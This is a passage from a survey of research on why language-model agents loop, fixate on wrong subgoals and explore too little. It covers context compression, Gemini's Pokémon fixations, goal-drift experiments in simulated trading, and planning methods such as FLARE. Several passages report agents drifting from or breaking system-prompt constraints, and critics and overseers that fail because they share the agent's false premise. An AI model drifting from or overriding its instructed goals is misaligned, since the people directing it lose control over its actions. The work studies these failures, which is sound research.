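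The background rate fits the low figure from the deletion experiment. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of repeating itself at each of ten steps, more than a quarter of its runs would contain a repeat. The real probability varies from step to step, and the agent can repeat calls other than its latest one, but even a small chance per step adds up over a long run.

To reduce looping, Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of summary that list every action the agent has tried. The agent still looped in 52.0% of runs with a trace of its actions, 54.0% with warnings about them and 62.7% with a ledger, compared with 57.3% with the ordinary summary. The three new figures each come from a single pass over 300 tasks, so differences of a few points may be chance, but none of the lists brought the rate near 29.0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did worst with a structured trace of its actions, looping in 64.4% of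 compressed runs, compared with 47.1% with ordinary summaries.

This is puzzling, because a one-line record inside a summary worked nearly as well as the original in the deletion experiment. But the researchers wrote those lines to be correct, while a ledger may contain errors made by the model that keeps it. A ledger also gets longer, so the entry that matters may be one of twenty. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent often fails to use a record it has, and they then train the model on its own loops. The 25.2% figure supports that conclusion directly, but the ledger results support it only if the ledgers listed the repeated calls correctly.

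Further evidence for their view comes from a test of a harness that refused to run repeated calls and instead returned the earlier result with a warning. In 71.3% of tasks, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made, about the same as the 69.8% without the block.

Instructions don't reliably prevent loops either. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 50 instances of the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 grid to put them in order. In one condition, a program gave the model the current board, the valid moves and its previous move, then applied the move the model picked. This continued for up to 50 moves. The prompt told the model not to repeat moves.

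No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in 100% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% and Llama 3.1 8B in 86%. GPT-5-mini mostly avoided loops, but in 68% of trials it kept making valid moves until it reached the limit. On average, it made nearly 47 moves to get about six moves closer to the solution.

Schepanowski and Ling's argument that the models failed to follow an explicit rule seems too strong, because the loops may have come more from planning without a history. A model could avoid undoing its last move, but it had no list of earlier boards, so it couldn't detect when a longer sequence of moves was about to bring it back to one of them. It also had to plan afresh at every move. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of the same puzzles when it could write out a whole solution in one go, with worked examples of a search method in the prompt. The loops occurred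 in 2025 models working without code or other tools. A model that can write a short search program would have no trouble with the puzzle.

Keeping the agent's full history can also lead to repetition. Gemini 2.5 Pro can take in more than a million tokens, but when it played Pokémon in 2025, it began to favour repeating actions from its history over making new plans once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens. This is an anecdote from one game and one harness, without a controlled experiment. The behaviour resembles how repeated text in a chain of thought makes further repetition more likely, and it means that a bigger context window doesn't fully solve the problem.

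### Losing track of progress

In CodeGym, a summary can destroy information that the agent needs. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose the AppWorld benchmark, where this is much less of a problem. Its simulated apps keep their data, so an agent that has lost a search result can look it up again. If compression only removed facts, it should make agents take some extra steps there but do little other harm.

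Compressing the agent's history also made it less reliable. Min and colleagues ran each of 168 test tasks twice, using the model MiniMax-M3 and the summarising procedure of OpenClaw, an open agent framework. With its full history, the agent succeeded in both runs on 77.4% of tasks and in at least one run on 94.0%. With summaries at 4,096 tokens, those figures fell to 59.5% and 83.3%. The share of tasks solved in exactly one run rose from about 17% to about 24%, so compression turned some tasks that the agent could reliably solve into ones it solved only some of the time.

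*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports the same pattern for MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.6 Luna over three runs per task. It also finds that most summaries do little harm, while a few cause most of the serious harm.

To find out what goes wrong, Min and colleagues gave an agent different versions of its recent history and measured how much the probabilities of its next actions differed from those with the full history. They used total variation distance, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

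| Treatment of the most recent steps | Distance from full-history behaviour |
|---|---|
| Kept word for word after the old summary | 0.149 |
| Merged into an updated summary | 0.233 |
| Left out entirely | 0.289 |

Compared with the first row, summarising the recent steps (second row) did 60% as much damage to the agent's behaviour as deleting them (third row).

Min and colleagues then restored the apps to their state at 590 points of compression and let the agent continue for up to five actions, sometimes with the recent steps intact and sometimes with the new summary. On its first action, the agent made about 11 more errors per 100 attempts with the summary than with the steps intact. Repeated calls increased only slightly on the first action and more clearly from the second. This order makes sense if the agent first acts on a mistaken idea of where it is in the task, gets an error, and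 then repeats earlier calls to work out what happened.

Agents with summaries also had trouble stopping. Min and colleagues took the last decision in runs that had ended and sampled what the agent would do under each kind of context. With a budget of about 2,000 tokens, the agent finished the task in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, 66.6% when it had the full history, and 77.2% when the harness had dropped the oldest messages. An agent that doesn't recognise it has finished will keep acting, and many of its remaining options are things it has already done.

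Dropping old messages often works as well as summarising them, which suggests that keeping the latest steps in their original form helps an agent keep track of where it is. On a development set of 147 tasks, dropping old messages matched or slightly beat summarising at three of the four budgets, and fell far behind (42.2% against 72.8%) only at the tightest. Results on the test set were more mixed. At 4,096 tokens, MiniMax-M3 did better with summaries, 71.4% to 63.7%, because of the hardest tasks, while Kimi-K2.7-Code did better with old messages dropped, 58.3% to 46.1%. In CodeGym, dropping messages without a summary produced the most loops. The effect of dropping messages probably depends a good deal on how much an agent can recover by asking again.

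Min and colleagues say that their tests don't separate three possible causes: the summary may omit something, misstate the agent's progress, or contain the right information in a form the agent doesn't use. But they did improve the summaries without changing any model. They changed only the instructions for writing summaries, favouring versions that led to fewer errors and repeats in the next few actions. MiniMax-M3's success rate rose from 71.4% to 77.1%, still below its 85.7% with the full history. Kimi's rose from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above its 82.7% with the full history.

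This is hard to reconcile with the view that better summaries can't fix the problem. Chen and colleagues measured loops in a much weaker model, and Min and colleagues measured success in stronger ones, so both may be right about their own agents. A strong model may use summaries well enough that its success is limited mainly by their quality, whereas an 8-billion-parameter model repeats itself whatever the summary contains. Testing this would require giving the same summaries to both kinds of model.

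### Keeping the plan but losing the work

Developers sometimes keep an agent's plan intact when compressing its context, on the theory that the agent can always work out what to do next from the plan. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested how long a plan affects the model's internal computation in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating food and putting it on a table. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan before its second action. The researchers later replayed the same actions and observations to the model without the plan or the request for it.

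Before each action, they compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers from which it computes its next token, in the two versions:

contrast = 1 − cos(h_with plan, h_without plan)

A contrast of 0 means the two lists point in the same direction. In Llama-3.1-70B, the contrast averaged over 80 tasks fell 4.1-fold, from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell 5.6-fold.

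Mehta and Datta reject the interpretation that the model forgets its plan after one action. After the first action, both versions of the history contain the thought and action that the plan produced, so the version meant to lack the plan may still contain part of it. The two histories also differ in length. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched on, the contrast grew over the run instead of shrinking.

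A separate test on 30 tasks is more relevant to repetition. With the full history, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of 150 runs. When the harness kept only the standing instructions and the last four messages, success fell to 22.0%. Keeping the plan as well gave 20.7%, and regular reminders of the plan gave 24.7%. Because the harness also removed old actions and observations, and putting the plan back didn't help, the test is weak evidence that removing plans hurts agents, which is what Chen and colleagues cite this paper as showing. Mehta and Datta no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they can't say how much of the small differences is due to chance, but the fall from 56.7% is too large for chance to matter much.

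The plan in these runs listed places to go and objects to pick up, but not which steps the agent had completed or what it had found in the cupboards it had opened. Chen and colleagues found the same gap in Qwen3-8B, which was no less likely to make a call after reading that it had planned to make it. Mehta and Datta recommend that a harness keep the goal, recent observations, important tool results and unfinished subgoals alongside the plan.

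## How a false or irrelevant subgoal stays in place

An agent can get stuck if one of its goals is wrong, even when its harness keeps a complete record of its goals, results and finished steps. This is fixation, and it can persist while the agent keeps changing its actions.

An agent stuck on a false or irrelevant subgoal may have a false belief about the world that would justify the subgoal if it were true. It may understand its situation but choose a subgoal that doesn't serve the task. Or it may know what it should do and fail to do it. These cases need different remedies, because better evidence does little to help an agent whose beliefs are already correct.

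### The search for the TEA

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue, a Game Boy game, through a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants a special item called TEA instead. Gemini concluded several times that it needed the TEA, and it spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

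Gemini's error was a false belief that Pokémon Blue contained the TEA, an item from a different game. Searching for the TEA would have been a good plan if it had existed there, and Gemini was following its instruction to beat the game the whole time.

The same persistence helped Gemini elsewhere in the game. On a sloping road, a quirk in how the harness timed button presses trapped its character on one tile. Gemini spent four hours trying to get out by walking, using an escape item and digging, none of which could work there. It finally escaped with FLY, a move that carries the player to any town already visited. Until then, its log would have looked much like the log of the TEA search, because Gemini had tried many different actions toward one aim without making progress.

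### How a guess becomes a recorded fact

The design of the harness helps explain why hours of failed searching didn't make the TEA seem less likely to exist, as they should have. Gemini kept a written list of three main goals, along with further goals for things such as exploration and contingency plans. Every 100 turns, the harness replaced the sequence of actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the existing summaries.

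A false memory can pass into a model's goals and then into its summaries. For example, a false memory that the guard wants TEA leads the model to write down a goal to find it. The next summary, which a model writes with that goal in view, states that the player needs TEA. Once the history is gone, this guess looks like a record of something that happened in the game. Google describes goal-setting and summaries as general sources of such fixations, but doesn't trace these steps for the TEA.

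Google uses the term "context poisoning" for the worst cases, in which false statements about the game appear in many parts of the context and can take a very long time to undo. The number of copies matters because a model that corrects its summary but not its goals can reintroduce the error from the goals.

The example of the missing configuration file can show how much harm this does. That agent started out 80% sure that the file existed, which is odds of 4 to 1, and each failed search multiplied the odds by 0.7. Suppose that after each failure it also reads its own note saying that the file exists, and treats the note as new evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the file exists as if it doesn't. Then:

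odds after n failures = 4 × (0.7 × 2)ⁿ

After five failures, the agent is then about 96% sure that the file exists, when it should be about 40% sure. The note's multiplier should be 1, because the agent would have written the same note whether or not the file existed. These numbers are invented and a language model may not follow any such formula, but an agent that counts its own notes as evidence can become more confident as it fails.

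As a safeguard, Zhang's harness had a second instance of Gemini, with a different prompt, read the same context every 25 turns, criticise the play and try to point out hallucinations. Yet Google reports that this critic was also a source of fixations, and that such episodes were fairly common. The critic had the same training as the player, so it presumably had the same memory of the remakes, and it read the same goals and summaries. It could therefore catch a claim that contradicted the rest of the context, but it had no way to catch one repeated throughout.

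Poisoned contexts also produced strange plans. In one case, Gemini planned to enter and leave a house in case that made a guard move. In others, it let all its Pokémon faint on purpose instead of trying to walk out, because the game then sends the player to the nearest Pokémon Center. This costs the player half their money.

For a second run, the prompt told Gemini to act as a player completely new to the game and to ignore what it knew about events and item locations. Google says this at least partly worked, and the model avoided several hallucinations from other games. The overall goal stayed the same, so the result fits a failure of belief, though it only compares one run with another. But the instruction also covered true memories, and Google thinks it may have hurt Gemini's play at a few critical points.

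### Solving the familiar problem

A model can replace its current situation with a remembered one even when it has no notes and no long history. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) calls this reasoning rigidity, and defines it as when a model understands the conditions of a problem but ignores or mistrusts them, and falls back on a preferred line of reasoning that is wrong for that problem. The paper introduces a diagnostic set, ReasoningTrap, with 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. Each item pairs an original problem with a modified version that has a different solution and answer.

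For example, a modified river-crossing puzzle might give the farmer a boat that can carry everything at once. A model that still takes the goat across first has solved the original puzzle. The two versions have different answers, so the model's answer indicates which one it worked on.

It's harder to say why the model worked on the wrong puzzle. It may have misread the new condition, which isn't rigidity under this definition. To count as rigidity, the chain of thought has to state the condition correctly and then depart from it. Even then, "ignore" and "mistrust" describe different failures. A model that treats the big boat as a typing error is wrong about what the puzzle's author meant, and a sentence confirming the boat's size should correct the mistake. A model that accepts the boat's size but still uses the old solution has failed to follow an instruction, and the extra sentence may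 not help.

The model also gets no feedback while it works on these problems, whereas Gemini kept getting evidence from the game that its search was failing.

### A key that opens nothing

An agent can also pursue an irrelevant subgoal when it can see everything it needs to know. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, in a small grid world. The model moved one square at a time towards a goal square. It saw the whole grid as text, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything.

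The researchers built grids in which a locked door blocked the way, so the agent had to fetch a key. In a second type, they removed the door but left the key. In a third, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. They compared this third type with otherwise identical grids that had no key.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Moves that were optimal | Runs in which the agent picked up the key |
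|---|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
| Two paths, key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two paths, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

When the key was useful, the agent handled it almost perfectly. With the door gone, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The 75% figure matters less than it seems to, because fewer than 3% of moves were non-optimal and some moves would bring the agent closer to the key by accident.

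On the grids with two paths, an agent with no preference would take the path with the key about half the time, so 67.3% suggests that the key attracts it. But choosing that path isn't an error, because both paths are equally short. Arghal and colleagues report that the key lowered the success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%. With about 100 runs on each side, this gap could easily be due to chance.

They suggest that the goal in the prompt competes with associations from training, where keys in games usually mean progress. This would be a failure of goal selection. The prompt may also have been partly responsible, since it explained the symbols for keys and doors, and a model might take that as a hint that keys matter. Either way, the agent still reached the goal in nearly every run without a door. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can pick up an irrelevant subgoal, but this agent soon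 stopped pursuing it.

Training may also lead models to put some aims ahead of written instructions in more realistic work. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 multi-step coding tasks with a constraint in the system prompt. The models broke the constraint more often when it opposed a value they strongly favour.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20B's mistakes came from false beliefs by using probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's hidden states. The probes classified each grid cell as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The better type of probe was correct about 70% of the time. Its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two cells off on average, even on the largest grids, but its predictions for the walls were less precise.

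The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude on a conference poster that imperfect beliefs explain many apparent failures better than a lack of goal-directedness does.

That conclusion is plausible, but a decoded map mixes the probes' errors with the model's. Overall, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded maps, compared with about 87% on the real ones, so the decoded maps account for its behaviour slightly less well. Altering the hidden states at a single layer, in the positions the probes read, didn't change what the agent did. The researchers also trained the probes on grids without keys. The probes can therefore help explain why the agent gets lost, but they can't show whether it believed that a useless key had a use.

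### A means that outlasts its end

A subgoal that was right when the agent adopted it can later become wrong. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested whether agents drop such a subgoal in time. Their agent manages investments for a fictional firm, Apex Capital, with the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The system prompt tells it to first maximise profits until the fund reaches a certain size, because a larger fund can take part in large sustainable investments. The agent has to check the fund's size with a tool, notice when it has passed the threshold, and go back to cutting emissions.

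The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps, with each step standing for a quarter of a year. The researchers then scored the next ten steps in two ways, each time comparing the agent with a baseline run that had no profit phase:

drift through action = a(baseline) − a(test)

drift through inaction = h(test) − h(baseline)

Here a is the share of available money the agent invested in low-emission stocks, and h is the share of its final portfolio still in high-emission stocks. If the agent invested 80% of its available money in low-emission stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test, its drift through action is 0.2. Negative values count as 0.

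Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, but its score for drift through inaction reached 0.72 in the hardest condition, which had a 64-step profit phase followed by emails and news articles that argued for profit. In that condition, it bought stocks that fit its goal but kept others that didn't. The other models also drifted more through inaction than through action, although the prompt had told them to sell high-emission stocks in the second phase.

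At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a wrong answer, even in the condition where it left so many stocks unsold, so its failure there was in carrying out the instruction. GPT-4o mini's answer was at least partly wrong in a large majority of runs. When there were no emails or articles arguing for profit, the wrong answers were nearly always a blend of the two goals, as if the agent had come to treat the means as part of the goal. These answers are only indirect evidence of what guided the trades, because a model can also infer a goal from what it has bought.

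To find out what keeps the old aim in place, Arike and colleagues changed parts of the agent's history.

| Change to the profit phase | Effect on drift |
|---|---|
| Filler text of the same length in place of the whole phase | Much lower in nearly every case |
| Random strings in place of the agent's replies, tool calls and results | Rose with the number of random replies |
| GPT-4o mini continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history | Lower than with its own history |
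| Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued from GPT-4o mini's history | Higher than with its own history |
| Empty history, with the portfolio left as it was | No longer rose with the length of the phase |

The results with filler text make it unlikely that the agents drifted only because the system prompt was far back in the context. Arike and colleagues favour pattern-matching as the main cause, meaning that the agent continues the behaviour it sees in its own record. They call the test with random strings only suggestive, since most of the correlations, and most of the differences after the models swapped histories, weren't statistically significant. That test is also weak because an agent that copies gibberish can't place trades, so it gets the maximum drift score without pursuing profit.

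The result with an empty history is better evidence, because the agent kept its instructions and all its stocks and lost only the record of having pursued profit. Without that record, longer profit phases no longer led to more drift. The record's effect resembles the way repeated text makes further repetition more likely, except that the agent continues an aim rather than a sentence.

Clearing the history probably wouldn't have helped Gemini get past the guard, because its harness already cleared the action history every 100 turns but kept the summaries and the goal list. Clearing the history removes a bad goal only if the goal isn't also recorded in something the harness keeps.

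### Knowing the goal without acting on it

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They swapped the goals, so that cutting emissions was now the means and profit the end. The newer models consistently recognised when to switch, and most drifted little afterwards. However, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with or without extended reasoning, identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it.

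More models failed when they took over from a weaker one. GPT-4o mini went through a 32-step emissions phase and ten more steps, and a newer model then continued from its history. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others also identified the correct goal and put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell GPT-4o mini's environmental stocks.

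The scoring affects how serious this looks. Menon and colleagues measured drift from the state of the portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total

The score is 0 if all the agent's money is in the right stocks and 1 if it is all in the wrong ones. An agent with 80% of its money in inherited stocks and 20% in profitable ones scores 0.8, even if every purchase it has made was correct. A high score may therefore mean only that the agent hasn't sold the inherited stocks, not that it is still pursuing the old aim.

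Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt explicitly requires the agent to use its total budget, and because the same models recovered fully in other settings. They also tested the effect of the prompt's wording in a related setup, where the goal didn't change and the newer models again took over from a drifting GPT-4o mini. GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't specify that the budget included stocks already held, but followed the goal consistently when it did. The ambiguous instruction caused that model's drift, but clearer wording made little difference to the others.

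A model's resistance to drift also doesn't correspond to how strictly it obeys its system prompt. In another test, the researchers gave each model a system prompt and then a user message that asked for the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B was the next most obedient to it, though it was among the models most prone to drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, but it resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B in several settings. A model can therefore rank its instructions correctly and still drift because of its history.

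Extended reasoning helped in some tests and not in others. When the researchers rewrote the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably adopted the new goal with extended reasoning and consistently failed to without it. When it failed, the model may have missed the change or given more weight to what it had been doing, and it isn't possible to tell which from its trades. Extended reasoning didn't help the same model when the emissions phase was followed by a switch to profit.

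Recovery also depends on the setting. Menon and colleagues built a second environment in which the agent orders a queue in an emergency room, and most models recovered from an inherited history there. The researchers think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than trading. Another possible reason is that patients leave the queue as doctors see them, so earlier decisions disappear by themselves, while stocks stay in the portfolio until the agent sells them. All of these tests are small, with ten runs per condition for trading and five for the emergency room.

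### When the correction shares the error

When a fixation rests on a false belief, correcting the agent often fails, according to *Let It Go*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. The paper calls this problem Narrative Lock-in. The agent forms an explanation that is fluent, self-consistent and causally closed (it seems to leave nothing unexplained), then treats it as established fact. The explanation affects how the agent interprets new evidence, what it plans and does, and therefore which subgoals it chooses.

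The TEA search fits this description. The guard is thirsty, he wants a drink and the route is locked, which together make a complete story. Not finding the TEA in one shop doesn't contradict that story, because the TEA could always be in the next one.

According to *Let It Go*, user corrections, critic modules and self-reflection often fail because they can inherit the same false premise. Gemini's critic, for example, read the context that contained the error. It is more surprising that user corrections fail, because the user may know the truth. They could fail if the agent fits the correction into its existing story. If a player tells Gemini that there is no TEA in this shop, Gemini may rule out only that shop.

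The study tried to induce lock-in with controlled triggers in four models across eight task domains. It reports that lock-in is reproducible and its severity measurable, but describes these results as preliminary. Experiments designed to produce a failure can show that it happens under the right conditions, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

*Let It Go* also proposes an overseer called Nexus, which separates doing the task from supervising it. Its Observer logs what the agent did, and its WorldMap keeps a structured record of the task's state outside the agent's own notes. The Mentor compares the agent's claims with this evidence and intervenes when it finds a mismatch and judges the risk of lock-in to be high. In preliminary results, Nexus reduced the time agents spent on wrong paths and helped them recover.

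Unlike Gemini's critic, the Mentor doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. But an accurate outside record helps only if it covers the claim that is wrong. Zhang's harness already had something like a WorldMap for geography. It stored every tile Gemini had explored, took each tile's type from the game's memory and counted the visits, so Gemini couldn't corrupt the map with a false belief. Gemini still went looking for the TEA, because the map didn't record what drink a guard wants.

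The Mentor also has to decide when to object to a claim. Gemini had no evidence that FLY would get it off the sloping road until it tried. An overseer that stopped every unsupported idea would have stopped that one too, so the Mentor has to let the agent test its guesses and step in only after enough tests have failed.

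## Why agents commit too early and explore too little

Gemini got off the sloping road in Pokémon only when it tried something new there. Agents often stop trying new things much sooner. They spend their remaining steps on an approach that looks promising and never find out that another would have worked. This can happen even when an agent has a complete history and no false beliefs, because it has no information about options it hasn't tried.

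Researchers call it exploration when an agent tries an option to learn about it, and exploitation when the agent uses what it already knows.

### A goal that looks close

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 describes "topological traps", a kind of puzzle in Pokémon that was especially hard for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In these puzzles, the goal looks near and easy to reach, but the only way to it is a detour. For example, one floor of the Rocket Hideout is a maze of tiles that send the player spinning across the room. The correct staircase is to the south, but the player can reach it only by a roundabout route.

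Suppose an agent judges each move by how close it brings the agent to the goal, and the goal is just behind a wall. The agent walks up to the wall, and from there every move makes its position look worse. If it steps back, the best-looking next move is to return to the wall. It can get past the wall only by making several moves in a row that look bad.

The same model solved the Rocket Hideout puzzle when asked for the whole path at once. So it could find the detour, at least in that case, but had trouble finding it one move at a time.

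### Choosing the best-looking next step

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning works as a greedy policy. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a greedy one always takes the action that scores highest right now:

π(s) = the action a with the highest score û(s, a)

Here s is the current state and û is the agent's estimate of how good an action is in that state. The estimate doesn't have to reflect what the action leads to later.

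Suppose the agent repairing a program on a new server has three possible first steps, and we give each one an invented number of points for how much it improves the situation.

| First step | Gain from the first step | Gain from the best second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstall the program | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Skip the line that crashes | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Read the program's log | 1 | 12 | 13 |

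Reinstalling makes the error message disappear immediately, so a greedy agent reinstalls and ends up with 8 points. Reading the log earns only 1 point by itself, but it reveals which setting is missing, and correcting that earns another 12. If reinstalling also deletes the log, the agent can't go back and get the 13 points.

Wang and colleagues prove that a greedy agent can fall short of the best policy by any amount. For any state in which the agent scores action a above action b, they construct an environment where neither action earns an immediate reward, a leads to a dead end, and b leads to a state where the next action earns M points. The greedy agent chooses a and gets 0, while the best policy gets M, which can be arbitrarily large.

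Considering more options doesn't necessarily help. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial plans instead of only one. If it could keep two, it would keep the plans to reinstall and to skip the line, and drop the plan to read the log before the log's value became apparent. However many plans it keeps, a task can have enough high-scoring dead ends to crowd out the right one.

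Looking ahead does help. An agent that adds up the gains from two steps before choosing the first would see totals of 8, 7 and 13, and would read the log. But an agent with limited lookahead can still miss a reward that comes later. If it counts only the next k steps of a run of H steps, there are environments in which it loses at least this much compared with the best policy:

loss = R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

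R is the largest reward for a single step, and the brackets mean rounding down. In a run of 21 steps, an agent that looks three steps ahead can miss five rewards of size R.

The proofs are weaker evidence against reasoning models than the paper's title implies. They fix the agent's scores first and then construct an environment where those scores are wrong, so any scoring method that can make mistakes would fail. If the score accurately reflected everything an action leads to, the greedy choice would be best. An agent that had learned from many server repairs might score the log highest simply because logs usually help. The lookahead agent also knows exactly what each action will lead to and earn, which the greedy agent doesn't.

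The argument therefore depends on whether a model considers consequences in its chain of thought before acting. A model can work through several possible futures in a long chain of thought, but the theorems assume that the score does not include them. Only experiments can show how closely real models match that assumption.

### Traps in a network of facts

Wang and colleagues tested this with questions about a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link connects two things, such as a country and its capital. The agent starts from something named in the question and follows links until it reaches the answer. They gave the agent a part of the network that always contained a path to the answer, so missing information couldn't cause a failure. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, none of which is a reasoning model.

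They labelled a first move as a trap if its immediate score was among the highest but it led somewhere much worse than another available move did, such as a place from which the agent could no longer reach the answer. The table compares FLARE, the method Wang and colleagues propose, with three other ways of choosing moves. Accuracy is for ComplexWebQuestions, one of their three sets of questions, averaged over the four models and two agent frameworks.

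| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best next step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The trap rates partly follow from the definition of a trap. A move has to score highly to count as one, so an agent that follows the scores will choose many. The trap rates also don't fully explain accuracy, because beam search chose more traps than the greedy method and still answered more questions correctly. The recovery rates are more informative, because an agent choosing one step at a time almost never recovered from a mistake. All the methods performed equally well when the researchers forced them to begin with a correct move, and all failed when forced to begin with a trap.

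FLARE makes the agent compare possible futures before it moves. The model proposes up to eight actions, and the program simulates 16 short paths of up to three steps. A language model then compares the simulated paths and scores them, and the program uses these scores to update its estimate of every action along each path. The agent takes the action with the best estimate, then plans again from the new state. To choose which action to simulate next, FLARE uses a standard formula from tree search:

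priority = Q(s, a) + 1.4 × √(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1))

Q is the current estimate for action a, N(s) is the number of times the simulations have visited the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times they have tried the action there. The second term is larger for rarely tried actions, so the program keeps checking options that don't look best so far.

Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with the greedy method in five of six comparisons and trailed by 0.1 points in the sixth. But FLARE needs a way to predict what an action will do before taking it. Prediction is easy in a known network and much harder on a live server, where a command may have effects that nobody can simulate.

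Wang and colleagues also tested agents on 200 household tasks in ALFWorld, the text game in which Mehta and Datta studied plans. A ReAct agent succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised that to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%, a difference of less than one task in 200. So training can apparently give a model much of the same foresight without an explicit search. Wang and colleagues say the trained agent looks ahead to some extent, but its result still weakens their general claim that better reasoning can't replace planning.

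FLARE also changed how the agents failed. The researchers read 50 failed runs for each method and set of questions. Early mistakes made up a smaller share of FLARE's failures, while loops and stopping too soon made up a larger share.

### Moving one step at a time

Agents sometimes do worse when they can see the result of every move than when they must write out the whole solution in advance. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) found this in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks.

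Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 attempted the Tower of Hanoi puzzle either by writing the whole solution at once or by moving one disk at a time with a tool. The tool blocked illegal moves and returned the new position, and the prompt contained every earlier move. With the tool, the models' success rates collapsed at a smaller number of disks and they got stuck in loops, even though they no longer had to keep track of the disks themselves. With eight disks, when a model returned to an earlier position, it repeated a sequence of moves it had already made from there about 40% of the time.

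Schepanowski and Ling's models may have looped in the 8-puzzle because they had no list of earlier boards. Su and colleagues' models had their full history and looped anyway, so a missing history can't be the only cause of looping.

Su and colleagues compared each model's choices with those of a perfect player and a player who picks legal moves at random. As they added disks, the models' choices became less like both. This fits a model that, instead of moving at random, follows fixed habits that work on small puzzles and fail on larger ones.

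Memory may explain part of the advantage of writing the whole solution. The Tower of Hanoi is so well known that a model may be able to recite a solution from its training data, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini could also have recalled a solution to the Rocket Hideout, since many Pokémon walkthroughs are online. Memory is a less likely explanation for the 8-puzzle, where GPT-5-Thinking also did better when it wrote the whole solution at once, though with a more helpful prompt.

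Su and colleagues ran each setting only once. They had two models move one disk at a time, neither in reasoning mode, and tested the reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking and DeepSeek R1, only on writing whole solutions. The reasoning models did better than the others, but their performance also collapsed as the puzzle grew.

### Traps that a simple program avoids

If a model explores badly, a simple search program may beat it. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on three tasks, each with mediocre solutions that are easy to find and a much better one that takes more searching. The model had a fixed number of queries, and its score was the best result it found divided by the best possible result.

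In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point on a hidden curve by querying its height one point at a time. The curve has seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high, so a run that finds only the low hills scores about 0.25 at best. The simple program uses 80% of its queries on points spread over the whole range and the rest on points near the best one found so far.

TreeSearch hides rewards in a tree of 772 nodes, and the model can query only nodes next to ones it has already visited. Some branches give high rewards early but barely improve, while others start low and lead to the best rewards. The simple program picks its next node at random, favouring those that follow a high reward.

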